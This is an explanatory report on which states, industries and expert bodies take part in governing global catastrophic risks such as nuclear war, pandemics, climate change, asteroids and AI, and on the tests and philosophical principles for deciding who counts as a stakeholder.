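# Which industries and governments take part in governing global catastrophic risks

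## What global catastrophic risk governance is and who takes part in it now

Global catastrophic risk governance consists of the treaties, organisations, expert groups and company schemes through which people try to prevent or prepare for global disasters. It usually covers nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). No central authority runs the field. Governance developed separately for each hazard, and the participants differ widely. States do almost all the governing of nuclear weapons, while a fairly small group of volcanologists handles supervolcano risk. Anyone who drafts participation rules for a new arrangement, or judges those of an existing one, needs to know who already takes part.

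### The basic terms

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of loss on a world scale, usually defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people today. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses this threshold and reserves the term "existential risk" for human extinction or a drastic and permanent end to social progress.

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN's disaster risk office, adopts the 10% threshold but calls it arbitrary, a shorthand for the scale that researchers have in mind. The briefing puts deaths from COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million, or about 0.1% of the world's population, and concludes that a global catastrophe would be at least a hundred times larger, though the multiple is closer to forty if COVID-19 killed 20 million. It also reports criticism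 that the definition sets no period within which the deaths must occur and leaves out the damage to societies and ecosystems that may determine whether mass death follows at all.

Other papers set the threshold higher or lower than 10%. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) raises it to 25% of the population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and renames the 10% case "global decimation risk". It does so because a loss of 10% has historical precedents and a loss of 25% does not, though it too describes the numbers as partly arbitrary. Luke Kemp is an author of both works, so his own usage has shifted. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) sets a lower threshold, counting a risk as serious if it is likely to harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars, which includes COVID-19 where the other two thresholds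 exclude it.

The choice of test affects who should take part. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) reports that astronomers have found 878 asteroids more than a kilometre wide, a size that could alter the global climate. It also lists more than 11,000 known objects wider than 140 metres, and one between that size and a kilometre would devastate a region or a continent and kill millions. A body that applies the 10% test can concentrate mostly on the asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Fisher and Sandberg's test gives it about twelve times as many objects to consider, and much more reason to involve the civil defence agencies of particular regions.

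A framework is any standing arrangement for handling a global catastrophic risk, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectors. A stakeholder is an actor that a framework's rules entitle or require to take part. States are stakeholders in the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, the UN body that oversees asteroid defence, because any UN member state may seek a place on it. A company that hopes to mine asteroids has a strong interest in the committee's work but is not a stakeholder, because it has no such entitlement.

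A framework's coverage is the share of the relevant activity, capacity or exposed population that falls under it, and it does not necessarily rise with the number of members. Russia and the United States hold more than 90% of the world's estimated 12,241 nuclear weapons, according to the Global Challenges Foundation, so a treaty between those two could cover most of the world's arsenal. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons covers none of it, however many other states join, because the nuclear-armed states have stayed out.

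A framework has legitimacy when it is accepted as having the right to make decisions, and observers judge this by who takes part, how it decides and what it achieves. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has almost no capacity to review new science, so research institutes and science academies do some of that work. Rhodes and Kemp say these efforts are important but can lack some of the legitimacy of a formal process.

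### Five kinds of framework

Frameworks come in five broad kinds, and the practical difference between them lies largely in who controls entry.

Treaties bind states, which join by consent. The institutions that support these treaties vary greatly. When Rhodes and Kemp compared the Chemical Weapons Convention with the Biological Weapons Convention, the first had an organisation of about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around €70 million and an inspection system. The second had a support unit of three people and no means of verification, because negotiations to create one had failed in the early 2000s.

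In a national risk assessment, a government ranks the dangers to its own country and decides which ministries, companies and scientists to consult. The United Kingdom has been ahead of most countries in this. Stauffer and colleagues observe that these assessments are biased towards the most likely and frequent events, which gives lower priority to rare, enormous ones and to the people who understand them.

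A summit series is a run of meetings that ends in political declarations. Participants attend as members or at the host's invitation. The G20 group of large economies has issued several declarations on climate change. These are not binding, but Rhodes and Kemp say they have some power to shape norms and build momentum.

Expert networks admit people and institutions for what they know or can contribute. For example, the World Organization of Volcano Observatories links 80 observatories in 33 countries. Rhodes and Kemp point out that admitting members by fixed standards of qualification and experience can favour some groups and make a network less representative.

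Companies usually join industry schemes by choice. The UN Global Compact, in which companies commit to follow principles on human rights and social and environmental protection, had more than 9,500 corporate participants in 2019. Rhodes and Kemp suggest it as a model for making companies aware of catastrophic risks. This aim is modest because awareness would not oblige companies to act.

Governance arrangements often mix these kinds. Asteroid defence, for example, combines a committee of states, a network of astronomers and a planning group of space agencies.

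### Rhodes and Kemp's map

The widest survey of who governs which risks dates from 2019, when Rhodes and Kemp, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, carried it out for the Global Challenges Foundation. They adapted the Foundation's list of dangers into eight hazards, or direct threats: AI, asteroids, climate change, solar geoengineering, nuclear war, supervolcanic eruptions, unknown risks, and a category merging pandemics with biological and chemical warfare. They moved ecological collapse from that list into a separate class, drivers, which also included inequality. They took both drivers from a list of conditions that had contributed to the fall of earlier civilisations.

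For each hazard, they identified the main institutions that deal with it, a cluster that political scientists call a regime complex, and recorded what the cluster covers, where it has gaps and what needs attention. International law and intergovernmental organisations come first in the map, but it also includes agreements between two states, communities of experts, campaign groups, companies and the media. They defined governance this broadly because, for some hazards, nearly all the activity takes place outside governments.

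This breadth makes the map useful for studying who participates. A survey of treaties alone would have found nothing on supervolcanoes or advanced AI. But the map also depends on judgement, because Rhodes and Kemp aimed for a representative selection of institutions and did not try to list them all. They rated the size of the gaps for each hazard, but said more work was needed to establish on what basis, if any, gaps could be compared across hazards. Their account of who does what is therefore more reliable than their ranking of the gaps. They also could not assess how far intelligence agencies share warnings with each other.

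Nuclear war is the clearest example of a catastrophic risk governed by states. Rhodes and Kemp list global treaties, regional zones free of nuclear weapons, and bilateral agreements, mainly between the United States and Russia. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the safeguards behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outsiders have sometimes had influence, as when the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of campaigners, played a pivotal role in bringing about the 2017 prohibition treaty. The existing agreements have reduced arsenals, but probably not enough to avoid a nuclear winter, in which soot from an all-out war would block sunlight, causing severe global cooling and making harvests collapse around the world. Very little of this governance deals with the aftermath of a nuclear war. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writing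 for the Global Challenges Foundation, says that talks on nuclear and strategic matters still centre on the traditional powers and leave little space for campaigners, companies or even states without nuclear weapons. Wan thinks this is a mistake, partly because private firms now affect how wars escalate, and cites SpaceX's role in Ukraine.

States govern the risks of pandemics and of biological and chemical warfare together with three international organisations, which cover human health, animal health, and food and agriculture. These organisations rely on outside laboratories, and the World Health Organization alone had over 800 collaborating centres in 80 countries. Rhodes and Kemp judged the breadth of coverage good but the capacity weak. They cited a 2019 index that found no country fully prepared for an epidemic, and noted that in the 2009 influenza outbreak governments had put their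 own populations ahead of an effective global response.

Climate change has some of the most elaborate governance arrangements of any global catastrophic risk. States negotiate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the 2015 Paris Agreement, an intergovernmental panel assesses the science for them, and cities and regions act through their own networks, one of which includes more than 1,750 local and regional governments. Rhodes and Kemp found two gaps in these arrangements. They deal with average outcomes and include no procedure for responding rapidly if part of the climate system approaches a tipping point. They also deal with emissions but hardly at all with the supply of fossil fuels. The Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels, although the industry that produces them supplies most of the hazard, and no instrument of the climate regime bans exploring for them.

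Space agencies and scientists handle asteroid risk. The UN committee on outer space formally has the central role, but Rhodes and Kemp found that experts in national agencies and research institutes do most of the work, much of it funded by NASA. Two bodies connect these experts to the UN. The International Asteroid Warning Network pools observations, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group considers how to deflect an asteroid. The advisory group admits only those able to contribute to a space mission, and had 20 members and six observers in October 2025.

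The first real test of this arrangement came in 2025, and the Global Challenges Foundation describes what happened. On 27 December 2024, a University of Hawai'i telescope station in Chile reported the asteroid 2024 YR4. Observatories around the world tracked it, and three centres calculated its orbit independently. On 29 January they put the chance of an impact in December 2032 at 1.3%. A chance above 1% triggers an international warning, so the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs formally notified every member state, which it had never had to do before. The mission planning group met and concluded that it was too early to plan a deflection. The estimate peaked at 3.1% and had dropped to 0.004% by 24 February.

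A small group did the work and every government received the result, including those with few or no telescopes. This is an argument for narrow membership with wide reporting. However, the asteroid was only about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe, and the episode tested only the warning chain. It did not test preparation for an impact that nobody manages to prevent, which Rhodes and Kemp had found to be the weakest part.

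Similar groups of scientists work on supervolcanoes, but with much less support. An international association of volcanologists, with 52 national members in 2019, coordinates research and observation, while national bodies such as the US Geological Survey collect most of the data. No global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk, there is no standard system of alert levels, and some dangerous sites lack adequate monitoring. Rhodes and Kemp note that governance is weaker for supervolcanic eruptions than for globally catastrophic asteroid impacts, even though the eruptions are more frequent. They estimate that such eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years and such impacts about once every several hundred thousand. Aviation is the only industry with its own service, in which nine advisory centres track volcanic ash.

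No international rules deal specifically with solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the planet. A 1976 convention forbids hostile modification of the environment but endorses peaceful uses. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a near-moratorium in 2010, but it is not binding, and the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, is not a party. Academics have partly filled the gap with reports on governance, and a public backlash did more than any treaty to stop SPICE, a British field experiment. Governance of unknown risks is similarly incomplete. Governments, science academies and research institutes all scan for emerging threats, each for its own purposes, but no well-established mechanism combines their findings.

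Advanced AI had the least formal governance of all. Rhodes and Kemp singled out three catastrophic possibilities: cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons, and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a general system with roughly human abilities. On cyberwarfare, there was a non-binding manual that only NATO members had endorsed and an agreement among six states of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Talks on autonomous weapons had made no progress because the great powers lacked interest. Rhodes and Kemp called the development of high-level machine intelligence "ungoverned", which left companies and experts to govern it themselves. They wrote that many companies were actively engaged in safety work, but the survey they cite, by Seth Baum in 2017, found only 15 of 45 projects directly involved in safety research. Self-regulation therefore has a weak foundation, and Rhodes and Kemp themselves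 list its legitimacy and potential dangers among the matters that need attention.

The map's coverage of AI is the most out of date, because governments have since held a series of AI summits and begun to legislate for the most capable systems. The pandemic chapter was written before COVID-19.

Many institutions address the two drivers, inequality and ecological collapse, but their results have been poor except in protecting the ozone layer. Inequality falls partly under a set of tax agreements centred on the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and under a non-binding UN development goal. More than a thousand multilateral environmental agreements cover ecological collapse, yet Rhodes and Kemp found nitrogen, phosphorus, freshwater and atmospheric aerosols largely neglected, and the UN Environment Programme too short of resources to coordinate the rest. They attribute the success of the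 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, largely to its enforcement and its limits on trade with states that don't join, making it a rare case in which participation rules contributed much to a treaty's success.

The paper found that membership and mandates are fragmented across all ten subjects, and that no central body has the power to coordinate responses or look ahead. Adding more forums might not help, because each one increases the load on poorer states. These states already struggle to send people to existing meetings, and their absence makes those meetings less representative.

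A different list of hazards would also bring in different people. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed specialists on 302 recognised hazards, then used the 254 responses and a literature review to identify ten that could escalate to a global scale. They added climate change and AI as processes that amplify the others. Their ten leave out asteroids but include antimicrobial resistance, the disruption of infrastructure and faults in internet-connected devices, none of which has its own place on Rhodes and Kemp's map. Based on that list, drug makers, grid operators and device manufacturers have a strong claim to take part, and space agencies have a weaker one.

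Every list includes companies, and Rhodes and Kemp argue that they should not be excluded, though their influence may need to be moderated. They accept that in some notable cases firms have pursued private gain at the expense of wider benefits, which has given corporate involvement a bad name. But global rules affect companies, and companies can influence those rules even when they have no formal part in making them. Industry bodies also write technical standards that apply across a whole sector and can sometimes prompt governments to act sooner. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, have a direct interest in fewer and smaller disasters. Stauffer and colleagues similarly favor involving companies, because many of the worst hazards originate in technology, much of it from the private sector, and governments cannot deal with them effectively alone.

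Rhodes and Kemp's argument against exclusion is sound, but the second half of their position is much less developed. They offer no method for moderating a company's influence and no example of anyone doing it well, and they leave the legitimacy of non-state actors to future research. Anyone designing participation rules has to resolve both issues, because the rules have to define who can take part and what they may do.

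### The decisions a designer has to take

The order matters, since each answer narrows the choices that come after it.

1. What makes an actor a stakeholder at all.
2. Which economic sectors to include.
3. Which governments must take part, and how many have to join before the framework takes effect.
4. What each participant may do, from voting to merely observing, and how to handle conflicts of interest.
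5. Whether an industry's interests diverge from public safety, and if so, why.
6. What to ask of that industry as a voluntary commitment.
7. What to require of it through contracts, trade rules or legal liability.
8. How to test whether the finished arrangement is legitimate.

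## Deciding what makes an actor a stakeholder

Existing frameworks admit participants on very different grounds and rarely state them. In asteroid defence, the mission planning group looks for technical ability, while the UN committee is open to any member state, which makes sense only if being at risk from an impact is reason enough to take part. Designers who don't state the grounds can't explain why one applicant was admitted and another wasn't. Five grounds cover most cases: an actor may produce the hazard, be able to reduce it, be at risk from it, have to respond to it, or have knowledge needed to assess it.

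### Five tests

The producer test counts a firm or government as a stakeholder if its own activity creates or raises the risk. Nuclear-armed states, coal companies and laboratories that modify dangerous viruses all qualify. The main argument for the test is that these actors can stop the danger at its source and owe an explanation to the people they endanger. The test leaves out everyone who merely lives with the danger, and it identifies no stakeholders for asteroids and supervolcanoes. It is also a better reason to require actors to attend than to give them a right to attend. A coal company's emissions justify making it disclose them and answer questions, but do not obviously justify giving it a vote on emission limits.

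The reduction test covers anyone who could lower the chance or the size of a catastrophe, including actors with no part in causing it. A company that makes DNA to order qualifies because it can check what its customers order. Without such actors, a meeting can pass resolutions but cannot carry them out. But wealthier actors tend to be more able to reduce risks. No low-income country can deflect an asteroid and few can manufacture vaccines, so this test on its own selects mostly rich states and large companies.

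Under the suffering test, people are stakeholders if the catastrophe would harm them. The argument for this test is fairness, but it also has a practical benefit, because people who could be harmed by a risky activity but gain nothing from it have good reason to press for caution. The test gives a usable list of neighbours for a local hazard such as a chemical plant, but it excludes nobody when the hazard is global, so the designer still has to decide who speaks for eight billion people.

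The response test includes actors that would have to act once a catastrophe had begun, such as hospitals, grain traders, water companies and civil defence agencies. Most of them have no influence over whether it begins. A plan that relies on a grain trader to reroute shipments is of little use if the trader has never seen it. Existing frameworks often leave these actors out. Rhodes and Kemp, for example, found very little governance of the aftermath of nuclear war. The test excludes people who would need help but could give none, and producers with no role in an emergency.

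Finally, under the knowledge test, stakeholders include scientists, engineers and intelligence analysts, and sometimes people with practical experience, such as farmers who know what will grow in a cold summer. Nobody has lived through most of these catastrophes, so judging them depends heavily on specialists. Most of the public fails this test, as do governments without a strong scientific base. But useful knowledge is a better reason to give evidence than to share in the decision. In some fields, many of the best-informed people also work for the producers.

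### Who gets attention without a rule

When there is no written rule for admission, participation depends on whom the organisers notice. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) give a standard account of this from management research in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*. They use "stakeholder" more loosely than a treaty would, for groups with some relationship to a firm, whether or not any rule recognises them.

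They argue that managers face more claims than they can attend to, so they respond to three attributes they believe a claimant has. A claimant has power if it can make the firm do something the firm otherwise would not. It has legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim cannot wait and matters a great deal to the claimant. The more of these attributes a group appears to have, the greater its "salience", the priority that managers give it. The attributes combine to give seven types of stakeholder, from groups with only one attribute, which managers may barely notice, to "definitive" stakeholders with all three.

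The most useful type for catastrophic risk is the "dependent" stakeholder, which has a legitimate and urgent claim but no power. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, local residents had to rely on the state government and the courts to press their case. A low-lying island state in climate negotiations is in much the same position. A nuclear-armed state that ignores the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons is in the opposite position, because it has great power and doesn't need anyone's permission.

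Mitchell and colleagues' theory describes whom managers heed, not whom they should heed. A large oil producer's power explains why it gets a meeting but doesn't show that it deserves one. The mismatch between who has power and who deserves a hearing may also be systematic. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), the introduction to a volume on democratic inclusion, summarises the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that the party with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power, because its alternatives are worse. If so, a negotiated framework will tend to favour the producer and reduction tests, which powerful actors meet, over the suffering test.

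Judging stakeholders by urgency also disadvantages people who worry about rare catastrophes, because a risk of one in several hundred thousand a year is never urgent in the ordinary sense. They will lose attention to people with a problem this month. The theory works best as a check on a draft invitation list. A designer can use it to look for groups with a strong claim but no power, which are likely to be missing unless a rule includes them.

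### Everyone whom a decision affects

Political philosophers instead ask who is entitled to a say in a decision. The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is for, that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

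Robert Goodin defended a demanding version in a 2007 article, and Goodin (2011) restates it in *Democratically Binding*. The argument has five steps.

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it.
2. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until its outcome is settled, and the outcome depends on who takes part. Choosing participants by the actual outcome is therefore circular.
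3. The principle must instead cover everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect.
4. Almost every decision has some possible outcome that would affect almost everyone in the world.
5. Including people with nothing at stake does no harm. If people vote on their interests, those without any will vote at random and make no difference to the result.

It follows that everyone should have a vote on everything, in one global democracy. Goodin accepts this as the ideal, but grants that it may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable at present because people have so little sympathy for distant strangers.

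The fourth step applies easily to global catastrophic risk, because a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic could kill people in any country, though it seems strained for a decision about a town's parking rules. The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because random votes cancel out only on average. If a million unaffected people vote at random, the gap between the two sides will typically be around a thousand votes, and 500 affected people who all vote the same way would still lose about 31% of the time. On a committee that works by consensus, a single member with nothing at stake can block everyone else. So the claim that over-inclusion does no harm may hold roughly for large electorates, but it does not hold for a treaty body with twenty seats.

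Future people qualify by the same reasoning, since present decisions will affect them, but they cannot vote. Goodin thinks guardians can represent people in the near future, much as parents represent their children. This fails over longer periods. If a generation lasts 30 years and everyone has two children, a person has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years later (Goodin gives the number as 256), and cannot feel a parent's concern for each of them. Goodin would therefore protect distant generations through public duties written into law, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future to complain when the state breaches them. Goodin thinks a democracy that ignored those complaints would be acting undemocratically, even if the majority approved.

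Others doubt that the principle extends so far. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, argues that we cannot affect people several generations away, beyond those our ordinary concern for close descendants already covers. One familiar argument for a view like this is the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and which children are born, so a person born in 2300 under one policy would not have existed under another and cannot complain of being worse off. On this view, excluding distant generations breaches no principle. Gustaf Arrhenius takes the opposite position in a collection of papers, Bowman (2022), *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, and imagines "guardian angels" who vote in the interests of future people. He finds that some versions of the principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view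 that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. A framework would commit itself to much less by creating a single office with a duty to speak for the future than by giving future people representation on that basis.

Defenders of the principle can make it usable in several ways when everyone is affected. One is to give more influence to those with more at stake. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that gives a person's vote more weight the more the decision affects her relative to others, and another, due to Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, that gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over decisions as they choose. Fung and Gray describe versions that count only fundamental interests, or only effects above a threshold. They add that people can also have influence without voting, through a right to speak or through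 a duty on decision makers to examine how their choices affect outsiders.

When a catastrophe might kill anyone, a minimum threshold of harm excludes almost no one from being a stakeholder. Weighting stakeholders by their risk is more useful, because the chance of dying differs a great deal between places. For example, a nuclear winter would threaten a country that imports most of its food more than one with large grain reserves. Weaker forms of influence, such as giving evidence, are the most practical, because many more people can give evidence than can take part in making decisions.

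Some philosophers reject the principle even in these milder forms. In Fung and Gray's account, Anna Stilz objects that it lets outsiders override a community that shares values and wishes to govern itself by them. She adds that a vote may not protect the vulnerable, because minorities can be outvoted and people in a worldwide electorate may lack the information to vote well. Laura Valentini accepts that decision makers should consider the interests of those affected, but denies that being affected determines who gets to decide. Stilz's first objection is weaker for catastrophic risks than for other issues, because a community's right to govern itself hardly includes a right to risk everyone else's lives. Her worry about minorities is harder to answer, and it suggests that the most exposed groups need guaranteed protections as well as a say in decisions.

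### Those whom a rule binds

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who must obey the rule in question. Its reasoning is that governments coerce people, and coercion needs a justification those people could accept. Giving them a share in making the rules provides that justification. People the rules don't bind may still suffer from them, but they aren't being coerced, so they have no claim of this kind.

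Fung and Gray use Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* to show how much the two principles can differ. In the novel, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which improves the climate in some countries and brings worse storms to others. The countries with worse storms would have a say in regulating him under the all-affected principle, but not if only those subject to American law had one.

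The narrower principle still appeals to anyone designing a framework because it produces a finite list, the states that sign and the firms that national law will then bind, and gives these actors a reason to comply. It also has two serious defects. A framework binds nobody before it exists, so the designer has to decide whom to regulate before using the principle to decide whom to invite. States can also usually decline to be bound, so the principle would give a say in the nuclear prohibition treaty only to states without nuclear weapons.

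Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Among Bowman's contributors, Vuko Andrić and Ludvig Beckman defend the all-subjected principle, David Miller criticises both it and the all-affected principle, and Goodin and Arrhenius examine and reject several ways of defining who is "subject" to a law. Goodin also notes there that the all-subjected principle would extend the vote far beyond present electorates, so it is less of an alternative to the all-affected principle than its supporters hope. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) later conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that it is best treated as one part of the all-affected principle, since being bound by a rule is one way of being affected by it. That seems right for catastrophic risk. Firms that a rule will bind have a good claim to comment on whether it is workable, but the people it is meant to protect have claims too.

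### A few producers or many vulnerable points

Luke Kemp, Rhodes's co-author, has argued that catastrophic risk comes from a small number of actors. In a BBC article quoted by his research centre, CSER, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power". More recently, in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he named the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry as "agents of doom" and denied that humanity at large creates these threats.

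The reasoning behind Kemp's claim is that such hazards take enormous resources to produce, that few groups have those resources, and that these groups keep the profits while everyone shares the danger. The evidence is strong for nuclear weapons. Two states own most of them, and in the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike. For climate change, the strength of the evidence depends on whether emissions are attributed to the companies that sold the fuel or to the people who burned it. About a hundred producers account for most carbon dioxide emissions by the first method. The second spreads responsibility across billions of people, though the United States, the European Union and China together still account for more than half of all emissions to date. Kemp's claim does not cover asteroids, volcanic eruptions or natural pandemics.

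A second school of thought identifies stakeholders by starting with vulnerability. The number of people a hazard kills depends partly on food stocks, power grids, hospitals and trade, and a great many actors influence these. In 2023, Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman searched the literature for terrorist groups with both the wish and the means to destroy humanity and found none. They also focused on vulnerability, recommending building resilience and repairing social weaknesses as the best way to lower the risk.

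For nuclear war, Kemp's claim implies that nine governments and the companies that build and maintain their weapons should be invited to take part in governance. His description of them as secretive also suggests that they should have to disclose information and submit to inspection as conditions of taking part. The vulnerability view implies inviting grain exporters, fertiliser makers, shipping lines, food agencies and the governments of countries that import most of their food. Official lists of critical sectors can help identify others to include under this view.

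Kemp's list is the right starting point for a framework meant to prevent a hazard, and the longer list for one meant to limit the damage. The disagreement is over which approach will achieve more, and that depends on whether anyone can make the producers change course. If the nuclear-armed states refuse, reducing vulnerability may be most of what the other 180 or so governments can do. Even a preventive framework should include members beyond Kemp's list, since otherwise nine governments would decide how much danger everyone else has to accept.

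### Selecting by survey

Some organisations ask people which risks matter and work from the answers instead of choosing a test. Two large surveys show how much those answers depend on who is asked.

For its *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) surveyed over 1,100 people in 136 countries from governments, business, civil society and academia. Respondents assessed 28 risks, which the organisers had selected from more than a hundred candidates. Each risk's importance score combined how likely and how severe respondents thought it was. Failure to act on climate change ranked first, with a score of 37.2. "Biorisks" ranked 11th, a new pandemic 12th, weapons of mass destruction 16th, AI and other frontier technologies 17th, and events in space last.

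The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveyed people in its own network for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, according to the method statement for its *Global Risks Perception Survey 2025-2026* (2026). When respondents chose which of 33 risks was most likely to present a material global crisis in 2026, 18% picked geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of trade and finance as weapons between states. Infectious diseases and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and hazards were each picked by about 1%, or roughly a dozen people.

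Neither survey sampled the general public, and who is sampled matters because many scores are close. In the UN ranking, only 1.3 points separate biorisks in 11th place from AI in 17th. Answers also differ by region. A new pandemic was among the top ten concerns in sub-Saharan Africa and in eastern and south-eastern Asia, but not in Europe and North America. Weapons of mass destruction made the top ten only in North Africa and western Asia. A sample with more Europeans would therefore probably rank pandemics lower and weaken the case for including health ministries.

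The wording of the question can matter as much as the sample. In the World Economic Forum's survey, the same network ranked harmful outcomes of AI 30th for severity over two years and fifth over ten. The Forum's separate *Executive Opinion Survey* (2026) asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about threats to their own countries over two years. Its sample is much larger, but it is better suited to finding out what worries companies at home than what could kill a tenth of humanity. None of these surveys included a question about the latter.

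A framework that invited only the sectors connected with the UN's top ten risks would leave out pandemic specialists, because pandemics ranked eleventh. Surveys are less useful for setting a cut-off than for finding neglected concerns, especially when the organisers publish results by region and profession. The UN also asked who was best placed to act on each risk, which is close to the reduction test. The most common answer was joint action by several governments, followed by governments working with civil society or business. This is useful evidence about which partnerships people would support, though it doesn't show that any of them would work.

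### An engineered pandemic under each test

Suppose someone alters a pathogen so that it spreads easily and kills a large share of those it infects, and it then escapes or is released on purpose. A designer who applied the tests one at a time would draw up these lists.

| Test | Who gets in | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the hazard | State weapons programmes; laboratories that modify dangerous pathogens, and their funders | Hospitals, utilities, the public |
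| Can reduce it | DNA synthesis firms, research funders, biosafety regulators, police and intelligence agencies, vaccine makers | Most states without a biotechnology industry |
| Would suffer from it | Everyone alive, in practice through all governments; perhaps an office for future people | Nobody |
| Would have to respond | Health ministries, the World Health Organization, hospitals, makers of masks and drugs, food, power and water companies | Weapons programmes, most DNA synthesis firms |
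| Holds needed knowledge | Virologists, epidemiologists, genetic sequencing centres, veterinary laboratories, intelligence analysts | Most of the public and many governments |

The list of producers needs the most care, because some people who could cause a catastrophe, such as a terrorist who wants to start a pandemic, will not take part in governance. How much their absence matters depends on how likely they are to succeed. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled the problem in 2020 as a chain in which an attacker must devise a weapon, build it, test it, avoid capture and then spread it worldwide. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. To use invented figures, if a lone attacker has a 10% chance at each of the five steps, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. A well-funded programme with a 70% chance at each step succeeds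 about 17% of the time, so it would take nearly 17,000 lone attempts to equal the risk from one attempt by the programme. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that powerful actors account for most of the present risk even though there are fewer of them.

At least for now, this supports a short list of producers, made up of governments and large institutions. They acknowledge that the conclusion depends on technology. If better tools raised the lone attacker's chance of success to 30% at each step, about 69 attempts would equal one by the programme. DNA synthesis firms and others who can block an attacker's path would then matter far more, and a framework that had invited only the producers would wrongly leave them out.

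Several actors appear on more than one list. A laboratory that modifies viruses may produce the hazard, be able to reduce it by changing its own procedures, and employ some of the few people who understand it. A water company and a family in a city without an intensive care ward each appear on only one list. Ranking actors by the number of lists they appear on would put the laboratory above the family, although the family may have the most to lose and no other means of protecting itself. It is better to keep the lists separate and record why each participant is included. The laboratory is included because it must account for its work and can explain it, and the family's representative because the family has a right to be represented.

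## Choosing which economic sectors to include

Few frameworks can deal with companies individually, so designers usually group them into sectors and invite representatives of each. Most rich countries already have a list to start from. In OECD figures from 2018, about 90% of the 34 member countries that answered a survey had designated certain infrastructure sectors as critical. But governments drew up these lists to keep essential services running at home, not to prevent or survive a global catastrophe. Before using one, a designer has to work out which industries it leaves out and what being listed brings to those it includes.

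### How official lists work

In the United States, presidents designate critical infrastructure sectors by directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the current 16: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, finance, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transport, and water. A council of senior federal officials helps the Secretary of Homeland Security review the list. Its charter comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024), which coordinates work across all the sectors.

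The usual definition of critical infrastructure comes from a law that Congress passed shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers systems and assets so vital that losing them would seriously weaken national security, the economy or public health. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea to military theorists between the two world wars, who wanted to find the industries whose destruction would cripple an enemy. Officials now look for the same weak points to defend them. They therefore choose industries based on how much their failure would harm the country, regardless of whether their continued operation might harm the world.

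A federal agency is responsible for each sector, such as the Treasury for finance or the Department of Agriculture for food. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads or co-leads ten of the 16 sectors. Each sector has one council for companies and trade associations and another for government officials. Many sectors also have centres that collect and circulate warnings. According to Johnson (2026), *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, companies in a designated sector can get security software, tailored threat intelligence and help with incidents from the government, often free of charge.

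American companies have had few duties in return, because most of the system is voluntary. A 2022 law required CISA to make many of them report cyberattacks, but in February 2026 the agency was still arranging meetings to hear objections to its draft rule. Being on the list can also bring unplanned benefits. In March 2020, CISA issued advisory guidelines on which workers were critical, to help states decide whom to exempt from pandemic closures. Some business leaders treated the guidelines as authority to stay open, and some states wrote them into their own rules.

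The European Union emphasises duties more. Its 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities covers 11 sectors and gave member states until July 2026 to identify the most important organisations in them. Those organisations must assess their own risks, take measures against them and report serious disruptions, normally within 24 hours. A companion directive on cybersecurity, known as NIS2, covers 18 sectors and applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations. The most important of these face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

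The United Nations instead uses nine "major groups", which governments recognised at the 1992 Earth Summit for work on sustainable development: women, children and young people, indigenous peoples, non-governmental organisations, local authorities, workers and trade unions, business and industry, scientists, and farmers. These include many people whom an infrastructure list leaves out, but a coal company, a vaccine maker and a reinsurer are all represented through one group, business and industry. Whichever of them has the largest trade association is likely to dominate it.

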